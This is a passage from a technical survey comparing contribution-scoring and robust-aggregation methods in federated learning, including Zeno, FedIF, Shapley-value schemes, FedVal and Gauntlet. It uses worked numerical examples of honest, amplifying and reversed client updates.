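The server ranks the clients, drops a fixed number with the lowest scores and averages the others. It picks the examples for scoring after the updates arrive, so clients cannot tailor their updates to those examples. The paper defines the penalty on gradients instead of updates, and its experimental settings correspond to λ = 0.05. With that value, the honest clients in the example score about 0.36. The tenth client scores 0.007 without amplification and −8.35 with it. If the server drops one client, it drops the tenth in both cases,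 and the loss after the round is 0.125. The penalty lowers the amplified client's score by only 0.85, and the rest of the negative score comes from the increase in loss that the server measures.

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, of which 8 or 12 were faulty. The faulty workers trained on wrong labels or sent reversed gradients. With 12 faulty workers, Zeno was the only rule that converged in every experiment. The other rules were the mean, the median and Krum, which keeps the single update closest to its neighbours. Zeno used four images per round to score the updates. In theory, it needs only one honest worker, provided the server drops at least as many workers as are faulty. None of these faults made the gradients longer, which Xie and colleagues say is why the plain mean coped with eight faulty workers. They add that the mean fails when the magnitudes grow.

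*Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) replaced the measured fall in loss with the gradient attribution score, because evaluating the loss separately for every update takes time. With this change alone, the penalty would be essential. In the example, the amplified client would score 1.0 − 17λ and the lowest-scoring honest clients 0.5 − 0.26λ, so the amplified client would rank last only if λ were above 0.03. At λ = 0.5, the penalty would equal the second-order term. A size penalty is therefore a crude substitute for curvature that works if the server chooses λ well.

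Zeno++ does not depend on this choice because it first rescales every gradient it receives to the length of the validation gradient, which cancels the amplification factor before the server computes a score. The penalty is then the same for every client, so a gradient passes if its cosine similarity with the validation gradient is at least a fixed minimum. With the paper's settings, the minimum in the example is −0.08. The tenth client's gradient has a similarity of 0.24, so it passes, and the server adds a step of length 0.1 in its direction. This step lowers the loss slightly, to 0.481, whether the client amplified its gradient ten times or a thousand times.

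The minimum drops as the validation gradient gets shorter. Under the same settings, every update passes once the validation gradient's norm falls below about 0.31, even updates that point in exactly the wrong direction. The damage is limited because the steps are also short by then.

In the experiments on Zeno++, four or eight of ten workers sent −10 times their true gradient. Training still made reasonable progress with eight, but the server rejected about half of the correct gradients. That rate may be acceptable for a filter, since the rejected workers can send more gradients later, but it would be far too high for a server that accuses clients after a single rejection. Because of the rescaling, the factor of ten had no effect on the score, so these experiments tested only whether the server could detect the minus sign.

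### Separating size from direction

A server can remove the effect of amplification by dividing the gradient attribution score by the norm of the update. In the example, the honest clients then score 0.98 to 1, and the tenth client scores 0.24 whether it amplifies or not. Also dividing by the norm of the validation gradient, which is 1 here, gives the cosine similarity between the update and the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

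Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, made the same change to TracIn to solve a different problem. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. The model learned the zeros so easily that their losses and gradients became tiny. TracIn therefore gave them little influence, even though they caused the model to label all other zeros as airplanes. Normalising the gradients made TracIn much better at finding them. Across the estimators tested, a standard measure of ranking quality improved by up to 25 times. Raw scores therefore underrate attackers with small gradients, as well as overrating those with large ones.

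Normalising also discards the size of each update, and Hammoudeh and Lowd stress that large gradients have large effects on a model. The tenth client scores 0.24 whether it sends (0.1, 0.4) or (1, 4), but only one of these updates sets the second parameter to 0.4.

The server should therefore record each update's norm and its cosine similarity to the validation gradient as two separate numbers. It can still compute the raw score as the product of these two numbers and the validation gradient's norm. A large norm with an ordinary cosine suggests that the client trained honestly and then amplified its update. A strongly negative cosine suggests a reversed update, even when the norm is normal. The factor of −2 in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, for example, would turn a cosine of 0.98 into −0.98.

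Both numbers are also worth recording for each layer. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, the first and last layers held 0.04% of a network's parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's norm. A single cosine over that whole network would mostly measure agreement in those two layers.

### How FedIF turns scores into weights

FedIF, the method of Tang and colleagues, uses normalised scores to decide how much each client counts in the average. Its updates have the opposite sign to those here, so its formula has no minus sign. After the clients have trained, a round has four steps:

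1. The server divides each update by its norm and takes the inner product with the validation gradient. In the example, this gives 1 for three clients, 0.98 for six and 0.24 for the tenth.
2. It rescales the results so that the lowest in the round becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The three groups now have 1, 0.97 and 0.
3. It updates each participant's long-term score, which starts at 0. The new score is 1 − γ times the old score plus γ times the result of step 2. With γ = 0.3, the first-round scores are 0.30, 0.29 and 0. Clients that sit out a round keep their old scores.
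4. It divides each score by the total and uses the results as weights for averaging the local models. The published formula takes the total over all clients, but the weights add up to one only if the total covers just the round's participants.

FedIF gives the tenth client no weight in this round, and the loss falls to 0.125. This is because of the direction of the client's update, and the client would get no weight even without amplifying. Step 2 always gives some client a zero, so in a round with only honest clients, the one with the most unusual data gets no new credit.

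FedIF also normalises the updates only to score them. Step 4 averages the local models at full size, so an amplified update that points in a good direction is not scaled down. Suppose one of the clients that sent (0.5, 0) multiplied its update by 100. Its score in step 1 would still be 1, and its weight would be 0.113, one of the three highest. The model would move to about (6.1, 0), with a loss of 13. By contrast, *Federated Art Chase* (2026) uses FLTrust, a related rule based on cosine similarity, in a form that prevents any update from dominating a round through its size.

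A client can also exploit the long-term score by behaving well before it attacks. If the tenth client had built up a score of 1 over many rounds, one bad round would lower the score only to 0.7. The client's amplified update would then enter the average with a weight of about 7%, compared with 10% under FedAvg.

### How FedIF performed

Tang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with ten taking part in each of 100 rounds. The clients had moderately uneven shares of CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. The server used 2,000 test images as validation data. Some clients had wrong labels on part of their data, added random noise to every parameter of their update, or trained on adversarial samples, images altered slightly to mislead the model. The comparison included AFedSV, which weights clients by estimates of their Shapley values. The table gives test accuracy on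 CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | FedAvg | Krum | AFedSV | FedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clients clean | 62.5 | 47.4 | 63.1 | 63.6 |
| Wrong labels, half of clients | 54.0 | 28.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Noisy updates, half of clients | 40.2 | 48.0 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Adversarial samples, 70% of clients | 56.0 | 38.6 | 57.0 | 55.0 |

The row for wrong labels shows the mildest setting tested, and the row for adversarial samples shows the most severe. The noisy updates had the larger of two noise levels. On Fashion-MNIST the differences were smaller, and AFedSV often did better. With half the clients sending noisy updates, AFedSV reached 85.7%, FedIF 83.7% and FedAvg 79.4%.

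FedIF's clearest advantage over AFedSV is speed. Its aggregation took 0.18 seconds per round on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.8 seconds for AFedSV, which builds and tests many combinations of the clients' models. FedAvg took less than a thousandth of a second.

Tang and colleagues also removed parts of FedIF one at a time. Without the division by the norm, accuracy under noisy updates fell from 56.09% to 40.46%, almost exactly FedAvg's level. Adding noise to every parameter makes an update much longer and points it in a mostly random direction. Its raw inner product with the validation gradient can therefore be large and positive by chance, while its cosine similarity is close to zero. In the same test, accuracy rose slightly to 57.75% without the rescaling in step 2 and to 56.43% without the smoothing in step 3. With wrong labels, removing any one of the three parts lowered accuracy by two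 to three percentage points.

This ablation is the closest the experiments come to amplification, since the noisy updates were unusually long. But they also pointed in the wrong direction, which is what FedIF detects. Tang and colleagues did not test a client that trains honestly and then multiplies its update. FedIF also lowers a client's weight rather than flagging it, so to identify suspects, the server would have to set its own threshold on the long-term scores.

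FedIF failed on adversarial samples, where it did slightly worse than FedAvg in the most severe setting. Tang and colleagues explain that clients training on such samples send updates that point in nearly the same direction as honest ones, so a score based on direction cannot separate them. Their theoretical result bounds the loss after a round by the previous loss plus several nonnegative terms, so it limits how far the loss can rise but does not show that it falls.

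### Detectors from 2026

In *Secure-CHG*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) question whether size and direction remain useful late in training. They argue that honest updates shrink towards random noise as the model converges, so an attacker can hide among them. In their test of Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum, 20% of the clients relabelled one class of images as another. The defence broke down after about 20 rounds, and the attack succeeded 42% of the time on average over the next 30. Scoring against a validation gradient has the same problem. In the ten-client example, the gradient is zero at the best model, (1, 0), so every update would score zero there.

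Secure-CHG uses no validation data. Along with its update, each client sends the gradient of its final layer and its local training loss, which the paper calls hardness. The server multiplies the gradient by the loss and scores each client by comparing the result with the average over all clients. Clients with negative or negligible contributions get zero weight. Like GradScore, the method assumes that poisoned examples keep an attacker's loss high after the honest clients' losses have fallen. Che and colleagues report that backdoor attacks were 2.3 times less successful under Secure-CHG than under Krum.

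However, the paper's attackers control everything they upload, so they could report a low loss. The argument about late training also assumes that attackers' updates have about the same norm as honest ones, which isn't true of a client that amplifies its updates. If honest norms shrink to 0.01, a typical update amplified ten times has a norm of 0.1, still ten times the median.

Other researchers measure the change in validation performance directly instead of estimating it from a gradient. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) adds up each client's contributions to that change round by round, so the server can give noisy or adversarial updates less weight.

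## Scoring clients by what the model gains from them

If the server keeps each client's update, it can build the global model with and without any client and measure each version's loss on its validation dataset. A gradient attribution score only predicts these losses. Measuring them takes more computation because the server has to run a separate model on the validation data for every combination of clients it compares. The server also has to see individual updates, so these scores do not work without modification when encryption hides the updates.

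### Leave-one-out scores

The simplest score of this kind compares two models:

leave-one-out score of client i = performance with all clients − performance with all clients except i

A client's score is positive if the model performs better with the client than without it, where performance can be accuracy or minus the loss. To compute the scores, the server needs the global model from the start of the round, every client's update and weight, and a validation dataset. With ten clients, it evaluates eleven models, one that averages all the updates and ten that each leave one out. To score a client over all of training, the server adds up the client's scores from each round.

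In the ten-client example, the loss after the round is 0.181 when the tenth client sends its amplified update, (1, 4). Without that client, the loss would be 0.125, so the client scores −0.056. Without one of the clients that sent (0.5, 0), the loss would be 0.198, so that client scores +0.016. The clients that sent (0.5, −0.1) score slightly higher, at +0.021, because they partly offset the tenth client's change to the second parameter.

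The gradient attribution score reverses this ranking, with 1.0 for the amplifying client and 0.5 for each honest one. The second entry of the validation gradient is zero, so to first order, changing the second parameter does not affect the loss, whether the change is 0.4 or 4. The tenth client's score therefore depends only on the 1 in its update and not on the 4. In the measured loss, the second parameter's value of 0.4 adds 0.08. Measured loss also remains useful at the best model, where every gradient attribution score is zero. If nine clients sent (0, 0) from that model and the tenth sent (0, 1), the tenth would have a leave-one-out score of −0.005.

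A negative score does not prove amplification. The tenth client scores −0.022 even when it sends its plain update, because the model is better when the server averages only the other nine updates. The sign can also depend on how the server handles the missing update. If the server keeps each remaining weight at one tenth instead of averaging the nine updates, the plain update scores +0.005 and the amplified one −0.030.

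Amplification can also raise a client's score. Suppose the tenth client sends its plain update and one of the clients with (0.5, 0) multiplies its update by ten. The amplifying client's score rises from 0.003 to 0.144, because the honest updates cover only half the distance to the best model and the extra length helps in this case. A server that wants to detect amplification even when it does no harm therefore still has to check norms.

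### The Shapley value

Leave-one-out scores undervalue clients whose data overlap. If two clients send the same useful update, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero, although the model needs one of them. The Shapley value, which comes from the mathematics of dividing a group's earnings among its members, avoids this by considering every possible group, or coalition, of clients. Imagine that the clients join the round one at a time, and credit each with the change in performance when it joins. A client's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If v(S) is the value of coalition S and n is the number of clients, then

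Shapley value of i = sum over all coalitions S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before client i.

Suppose two honest clients, A and B, both send (0.5, 0), and a client C sends (1, 4). A coalition's value is the reduction in loss from 0.5 when the server averages only that coalition's updates, and the empty coalition is worth 0. A alone, B alone, and the two together are each worth 0.375. C alone is worth −7.5, C with one honest client is worth −1.531, and all three together are worth −0.444.

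| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.375 | 0 | −0.819 |
| A, C, B | 0.375 | 1.087 | −1.906 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.375 | −0.819 |
| B, C, A | 1.087 | 0.375 | −1.906 |
| C, A, B | 5.969 | 1.087 | −7.5 |
| C, B, A | 1.087 | 5.969 | −7.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.48 | 1.48 | −3.41 |

The three scores add up to −0.44, the value of the full coalition. A and B get most of their credit for diluting C's update. Without C, each would score 0.19. A server that pays clients by Shapley value should therefore remove the amplifying client and recompute the scores before paying anyone.

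In the ten-client example, the amplifying client's Shapley value is −1.15, and the honest clients average 0.16. About two thirds of the −1.15 comes from the orders in which the client joins first, when no other update dilutes its own. This makes the Shapley value much more sensitive to amplification than the leave-one-out score. When the tenth client amplifies its update ten times, its Shapley value falls from −0.045 to −1.15, while its leave-one-out score falls only from −0.022 to −0.056. But this weight on joining first also makes the Shapley value a poor measure of the damage in the actual round, where the server never uses the amplified update alone.

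*A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) lists the properties that make the Shapley value attractive for dividing profits. The scores add up to the total gain, clients that contribute equally get equal scores, a client that never changes the outcome gets zero, and scores for separate tasks can be added together. No other scoring rule has all four properties. Leave-one-out scores don't generally add up to the total gain. In the ten-client example they add up to 0.09, while the loss falls by 0.319.

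### The cost, and ways to reduce it

Computing exact Shapley values requires the value of every coalition, and n clients can form 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 1,024 for ten clients and about a million for twenty. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) gives the number of retrainings for ten clients as 10!, or 3.6 million, but this counts every order of clients separately, and many orders share the same coalitions. Even so, *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) calls exact computation intractable above about 20 clients.

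The original definition is even more demanding, because it values a coalition by the model its members would have produced by training without the others, so the clients would have to repeat the training for every coalition. The federated Shapley value of Wang and colleagues avoids this by valuing clients round by round. For each coalition of a round's participants, the server adds the coalition's average update to the actual global model and measures the resulting model's performance. It uses these measurements to compute each participant's Shapley value for the round, then adds up each client's values over all rounds. The clients do no extra work and send no extra data, and the number of coalitions depends only on how many clients take part in each round.

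To save more computation, the server can sample random orders instead of using all of them. Wang and colleagues give a formula for how many it needs. If performance lies between 0 and 1, and the server wants every score in a round to be accurate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 48,000 evaluations for ten clients, far more than the 1,024 needed for an exact answer. For twenty clients, it requires about 107,000, a tenth of the number needed for an exact answer. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and in practice researchers use far fewer orders.

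Wang and colleagues tested their score on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and ten taking part per round. In one test, 20 clients had some wrong labels. Leave-one-out and Shapley scores identified these clients about equally well when the clients' data were similar, but the Shapley scores did better with non-IID data. In another test, 30% of the clients trained on backdoor images, in attacks modelled on those of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The Shapley scores again identified more of the malicious clients than the leave-one-out scores did, but with non-IID data some honest clients also scored low.

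The test also showed that adding up raw scores gives clients selected early more credit than equally good clients selected later, because the model improves most in the first rounds. Dividing each round's scores by their overall size made both kinds of score much better at finding attackers. The divided scores no longer add up to the total gain, so a server may need one set for detection and another for payment.

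*Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) raises a related objection. A client scores zero in any round where the server does not select it, so two clients with identical data can get different totals by chance. Their expected totals are equal, but payment depends on their actual totals. For detection, the server should compare clients' average scores per round of participation instead of their totals.

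Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *GTG-Shapley*, found that about 98.5% of the time needed to compute round-by-round Shapley values for ten clients went into evaluating models. Their method cuts the number of evaluations in three ways:

- It skips a round, giving every client zero, if the global model's performance barely changed.
- It stops working through an order once the coalition performs about as well as the full group, and gives the remaining clients in that order zero.
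- It rotates the clients through the first positions, where most of the credit falls, so that a small sample of orders treats them evenly.

With similar data at every client, GTG-Shapley was 7.4 times faster than the next fastest method. In four of five settings, its scores were within 0.01 of those obtained by retraining a model for every coalition of clients. The hardest clients in these tests had 20% wrong labels or noisy images, and none tried to avoid detection.

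An attacker could exploit the first shortcut. If the tenth client in the example sends (−4.5, 0), which is an honest update multiplied by −9, it cancels the other nine updates and the model stays at (0, 0). The model's performance doesn't change, so GTG-Shapley skips the round and every client scores zero, although the attacker's leave-one-out score would be −0.375. A server that uses this shortcut for detection should at least compute leave-one-out scores before it skips a round.

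*ShapleyFL* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses estimated Shapley values to protect the model as well as to value clients. Its aggregation rule, AFedSV, sets each client's weight in the average based on the client's estimated Shapley value. AFedSV matched or beat FedIF in several of the tests described earlier but took about 500 times as long per round.

Reducing the computation does not solve the problem of choosing the validation data. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* points out that the participants have to agree on a test set. If banks share profits according to their scores, for example, each would prefer a test set that resembles its own customers' data.

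### FedSV: separating the low scorers

Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut (2024), in *FedSV*, use Shapley values to exclude malicious clients. Their method is different from the federated Shapley value of 2020, which other papers also abbreviate to FedSV. In each round the server:

1. estimates every client's Shapley value from a sample of orders, pairing each order with its reverse so that a client who joins early in one joins late in the other;
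2. combines the result with the client's earlier scores in a running average;
3. looks for the best way to split the clients into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group;
4. averages only the updates of the high-scoring group, if the split reduces the spread of scores within the groups by more than a set penalty.

The rule does not require the number of malicious clients as an input, but the choice of penalty matters. With the penalty set to zero, as in the experiments, the rule excludes at least one client in every round unless all the scores are equal, because any split reduces the spread. This happens even when all the clients are honest, so a server that flags excluded clients as malicious would need a higher penalty.

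The experiments had 20 clients, all taking part in every round, and each held only three of the ten MNIST digits. Between 4 and about 11 clients were malicious and reversed the signs of their model weights. When 40% of clients were malicious, FedSV's loss was close to that of FedAvg without an attack. Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to one another, also came close when it was given the exact number of attackers. When about half were malicious, only FedSV still worked. Otmani and colleagues counted a defence as successful if it kept at least 80% of the accuracy reached without an attack, and FedSV succeeded in every run.

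When the number of attackers had to be guessed, Multi-Krum did worse with 20% malicious clients than with 40%. In the 20% case, the attackers happened to have half of the images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The honest clients with the other half then looked like outliers, so Multi-Krum never selected them, and the model did not learn those digits. A score based on performance can show that such clients are useful.

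Reversing signs leaves the size of the weights unchanged, so these results do not measure how well FedSV handles amplification. Otmani and colleagues report similar results for added noise and backdoors but do not show them. They also leave the problem of handling more clients to future work.

Fei, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues take a slower approach, using the scores to decide which clients to invite to later rounds. In *Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (2025), they turn Shapley values into a reputation that falls more for a bad contribution than it rises for an equally good one. Accuracy was 7.14% higher on average than with random selection. However, a reputation cannot stop a client's first amplified update. *SI-ChainFL* (2026) addresses this by clipping updates as well as weighting them by Shapley value. Clipping limits how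 far a malicious client can move the model in one round, and a low score lowers that limit.

### FedVal: scoring each label separately

FedVal, the method of Valadi and colleagues, needs no coalitions. The server evaluates each client's model on its own, separately for each label, and compares it with the other clients' models. With the paper's settings, a client's score for one label is

label score = 3 × b × (clients' mean loss − this client's loss) / D + 9

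Here D is the average distance of the clients' losses from their mean. The factor b is at least 1 and grows when the clients do worse on this label than on the others, so that improving such a label raises a client's score more. The server adds each client's label scores to a similar score for overall loss, then uses the totals as weights in the average. It also tries five settings for how fast b grows and keeps the one that gives the lowest validation loss.

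Treating the whole validation dataset in the ten-client example as one label gives each honest client a score of about 10.7 and the amplifying client −6, which presumably means a weight of zero. The amplifying client would also score −6 if it didn't amplify, because dividing by D removes the scale of the losses. A lone client with a worse loss than the rest gets the same score whether its model is slightly worse or ruined, so FedVal does not distinguish an amplified update from an unusual honest one. Scoring by label reduces this problem for honest clients, because one with rare data can earn a high score on the labels its data covers.

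In their main attack, Valadi and colleagues pushed the model in a harmful direction and scaled the malicious updates by a fixed factor, chosen to do the most damage. On CIFAR-10, the model still learned with FedVal when 80% of the clients were malicious, while Multi-Krum and loss function-based rejection (LFR) failed at 40%. LFR also evaluates clients' updates on validation data, but it removes a fixed number of clients each round.

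The score formula alone probably doesn't explain this result. In a one-label version with eight clients sending (1, 4) and two sending (0.5, 0), the eight would still receive 63% of the weight. The search over settings for b may explain much of it, since the server could pick whichever average had the lowest loss.

With up to 20% malicious clients, FedVal and LFR also kept the success rate of a backdoor that relabelled horses as deer close to its level without an attack. FedVal worked with only one validation image per class against the scaled attack and 7.5 per class against the backdoor. The validation data could reveal this backdoor because it affected ordinary images of horses, but could not reveal one with an artificial trigger.

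The label scores also helped honest clients with unusual data. In one test, 70% of the clients had no examples of two of the ten classes. FedVal learned those classes, while most other methods had almost no accuracy on them. On handwriting from 3,597 people, FedVal reached 53% accuracy on lowercase letters, the rarest group, compared with 32% for FedAvg.

The score compares each client with the mean of all clients, so one client with an enormous loss can make a colluding client's moderate loss look normal. Valadi and colleagues consider this mostly irrelevant for classification because they expect the losses to be limited, but cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has no upper limit.

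### The trajectory Shapley value

*Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* defines a coalition's value without measuring its loss. The server trains the global model on its own validation data for as many steps as a client takes, and uses the resulting update as a reference. The value of a coalition is then

v(S) = 1 / (1 + ‖average update of S − reference‖² / ‖reference‖²)

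It is 1 if the coalition's average matches the reference, close to 0 if the average is far from it, and 0.5 for the empty coalition. Once the server has the reference, it only has to compute distances between vectors, not run a model for each coalition.

If the reference in the three-client example is (0.5, 0), the honest clients score 0.20 each and the client that sent (1, 4) scores −0.77. With measured loss, those scores are 1.48 and −3.41. No client can gain or lose more than 1 when it joins, however much it amplifies, so one extreme update cannot overwhelm the scores from all the other rounds. Unlike cosine similarity, the distance depends on the length of an update, so amplifying beyond the reference's length lowers the score even if the direction is right.

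FedTSV, the defence built on this score, adds up each client's values over the rounds and uses the total as that client's weight, or zero if the total is negative. The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, for 500 rounds. The server held 500 validation images and sampled 20 orders per round. Either 20 or 50 of the clients trained on systematically swapped labels.

FedTSV finished with the highest accuracy and lowest loss in both settings. With 20 malicious clients, it gave all of them zero weight. A rule based on leave-one-out scores separated malicious from honest clients fairly well but still gave most malicious clients small positive weights. With 50 malicious clients, FedTSV kept improving, while FedAvg made little progress after the early rounds.

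Many honest clients with non-IID data also ended with zero weight under FedTSV. The score penalizes their updates for differing from the server's reference, even when their data would help the model. A server could use these weights to protect the model, but a weight of zero is poor grounds for accusing a client. The experiments did not include clients that amplify their gradients.

### Gauntlet in open language-model training

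Gauntlet, the incentive scheme on the Bittensor blockchain, measures loss improvement in a live system where strangers earn money for their updates. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* describes its first run, which lasted 20,000 rounds. Written for client updates, the validator's main score is

LossScore = L(w) − L(w + β × sign(u))

The sign function replaces every entry of the update with +1 or −1 according to its sign, and β is a step size smaller than the one used in training. Larger steps made the scores noisier and the ranking of participants less consistent. The scheme works as follows:

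1. The validator checks many participants cheaply, for example for late or badly formatted updates and for models that have drifted from the shared one.
2. It picks five participants at random and computes their LossScores on a random batch of training text.
3. It ranks the five and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. Raw scores vary too much from round to round to compare directly, but the rankings are fairly stable.
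4. It also tests each of the five updates on text it assigned to that participant. An update should help more on the assigned text than on random text, which makes it harder to earn money by copying someone else's update.
5. It combines these results into a score that determines payment. The 15 participants with the highest scores enter the average with equal weight.

LossScore cannot detect amplification in this run because multiplying an update by ten does not change the sign of any entry, so the score stays the same. When a participant scales the whole update by one positive factor, the formula does not support the paper's claim that badly scaled updates will often score poorly. The system protects against amplification during aggregation, when it divides each selected update by its norm before averaging. It then takes the sign of the average, so every parameter moves by the same amount.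 Without the division by the norm, an amplified update could still decide the direction in which each parameter moves.

As with FedIF's long-term score, a participant can build up a good rating and then send one enormous update, which the paper acknowledges could disrupt the average before the rating falls. Normalising updates greatly reduced the influence of faulty or malicious participants in practice and did not slow convergence in a simulation where everyone cooperated. The designers expected the norms of honest updates to vary little, because every participant trains on a random share of the same public text. In ordinary federated learning, differences in norm may reflect differences in private data. The server also cannot run the test on assigned text there, because it does not have the clients' data.

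In simulations, a participant who processed twice as much text got a higher rating, and one who fell three rounds behind got a lower one. The live run produced a model about as good as one trained centrally for the same number of steps. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion.

*Covenant-72B* reports the later run with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At least 70 participants contributed during training, each expected to have at least eight high-end graphics processors. The system no longer took the sign of the average, so the size of an update could affect how far the model moved. It also scaled the updates relative to their median norm. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text.

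On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs included in the average. The system accepted at most 20 updates per round and also rejected some for failed checks or low quality, so the difference doesn't show how many participants were attackers. The two runs show that loss-based scoring combined with normalised updates can support training among strangers, but neither paper reports how many participants tried to amplify their updates or how many of those the validator caught.

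## When a score misleads the server

A contribution score depends on the client's update, but also on the server's validation data, the vector the server compares the update with, the aggregation rule and chance. Any of these other factors can give an honest client a low score or an amplifying client a high one.

### Honest clients with rare labels

Suppose a model's first parameter determines how well it recognises the common labels, and its second how well it recognises one rare label. The loss on the common labels is half the squared distance of the first parameter from 1, and the loss on the rare label is the same function of the second. Both parameters start at 0. Nine clients have only common labels and send the update (0.5, 0). A tenth client, also honest, has only the rare label. It sends (−0.1, 0.5), because training on that label alone makes the model slightly worse on the others.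 All ten have equal amounts of data, so the rare label makes up 10% of the total.

| Rare label's share of the validation data | Gradient attribution score of a common-label client | Gradient attribution score of the rare-label client | Leave-one-out score of the rare-label client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.032 |
| 10% | 0.45 | −0.04 | −0.024 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.008 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.38 | +0.033 |

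The rare-label client sends the same update in every row. The update looks harmful when the validation data lack the client's label, and almost four times as valuable as any other client's when they overweight that label. The client's scores are negative even when the validation data match the clients' data exactly, because a small loss on 90% of the examples outweighs a large gain on 10%. If the client multiplied its update by five, its gradient attribution score would be −0.5 in the first row and 1.9 in the last.

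The server can recognise this kind of false alarm by scoring each label separately. The rare-label client scores −0.1 on the common labels and 0.5 on the rare one, whereas a reversed update of (−0.5, 0) scores −0.5 and 0, so it improves neither. The norm also helps, since the rare-label client's update has a norm of 0.51, close to the others' 0.5. But if the validation data contain no examples of the rare label, the server sees only an ordinary norm and a slightly negative score, and it can't tell from the scores that a label is missing.

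Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, use "Mavericks" for clients that hold all or most of the data for a label, such as a clinic that specialises in one disease. They argue that Mavericks get low leave-one-out and Shapley scores early in training, even when the test data resemble the clients' combined data, and that these scores later rise to about the level of other clients'. They consider the later scores unfair too, because Mavericks often hold more data than others. Their proof is hard to rely on because they define a client's influence as the loss with the client minus the loss without it, which should be low for a helpful client, but then treat a low value as a sign of undervaluation. The example above supports the claim about early training without that proof.

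A low score can also prevent the model from learning the rare label, because a server that invites only high-scoring clients to later rounds stops receiving updates from the one client that could teach it. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) warns of this feedback and proposes alternating between high-scoring clients and clients the server has rarely tried. Huang and colleagues instead choose clients by comparing the labels each one holds with the labels in the whole system. Under FedAvg, this made training converge at least 26.9% faster than the existing methods they tested. But they assume all clients are honest, and a malicious client could misreport its labels.

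### Balanced and multiple validation sets

A balanced validation set contains equal numbers of examples for each label. In the example, it gives the common-label clients 0.25 and the rare-label client 0.20, so no client looks harmful. It also gives the rare label five times its share of the clients' data. That may be right for a diagnostic model that must not miss a rare disease, but a server that pays for average accuracy would overpay the rare-label client. Balancing also requires enough examples of every label, because a score based on only a few rare examples will be noisy.

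The server can score clients on several validation sets instead of choosing one mixture of data. *ATR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for federated learning, computes leave-one-out scores on several test domains and averages them, so each domain counts equally however many examples it has. Small losses in the other domains can still offset a large gain in one, so the server should keep the separate scores as well as the average. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) similarly computes a separate Shapley value for each client on each label, and uses these values together with the difficulty of each label to select clients. FedVal's label scores serve the same purpose without evaluating coalitions of clients.

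Validation data can be too narrow in ways other than its labels. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) used Shapley values to measure each client's contribution to three properties of the model besides accuracy: tolerance of noisy data, resistance to adversarial examples and equal treatment of demographic groups. No client was best on all three, and the scores were largely independent of one another. A client with a low accuracy score may therefore still make the model more robust.

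Some servers have no suitable validation data. For clients whose labels differ greatly, *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) estimates contributions label by label without such data. Many other methods that avoid validation data compare each client with the average of all clients.

### Comparing an update with an average that contains it

Xu, Lyu and colleagues, in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, present a method of this kind, known as GDR. Clients that contribute more receive a better model instead of money. In each round, the server:

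1. rescales every client's update to the same length and takes a weighted sum;
2. scores each client by the cosine similarity between its update and that sum;
3. blends the score with the client's earlier scores, and uses the result as the client's weight in the next round;
4. sends each client the summed update with its smallest entries set to zero, removing more entries for clients with lower weights.

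The score in step 2 is a quick-to-compute approximation of a Shapley value in which a coalition of clients is worth more the better its combined update aligns with that of all clients. In a test on MNIST with five clients, the three with wrong labels on 20%, 40% and 60% of their images had average scores of 0.19, 0.09 and 0.04, while the two with correct labels scored 0.33 and 0.34.

*A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (Xu and Lyu, 2020) introduced an earlier method, RFFL, which uses the same rescaling and the same kind of score. RFFL also permanently removes any client whose long-term score falls below a third of an equal share.

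In both methods, the server compares a client's update with a sum that already includes it. With a plain mean, which has no rescaling, a client can exploit this by amplifying its update. The table shows the effect in the original ten-client example, where the tenth client's unamplified update is (0.1, 0.4).

| Tenth client's amplification factor | Its cosine similarity to the mean of all ten | Its cosine similarity to the mean of the other nine | Similarity of an honest client with (0.5, 0) to the mean of all ten |
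|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

At a factor of 20, the tenth client ranks above an honest client whose update points straight at the best model.

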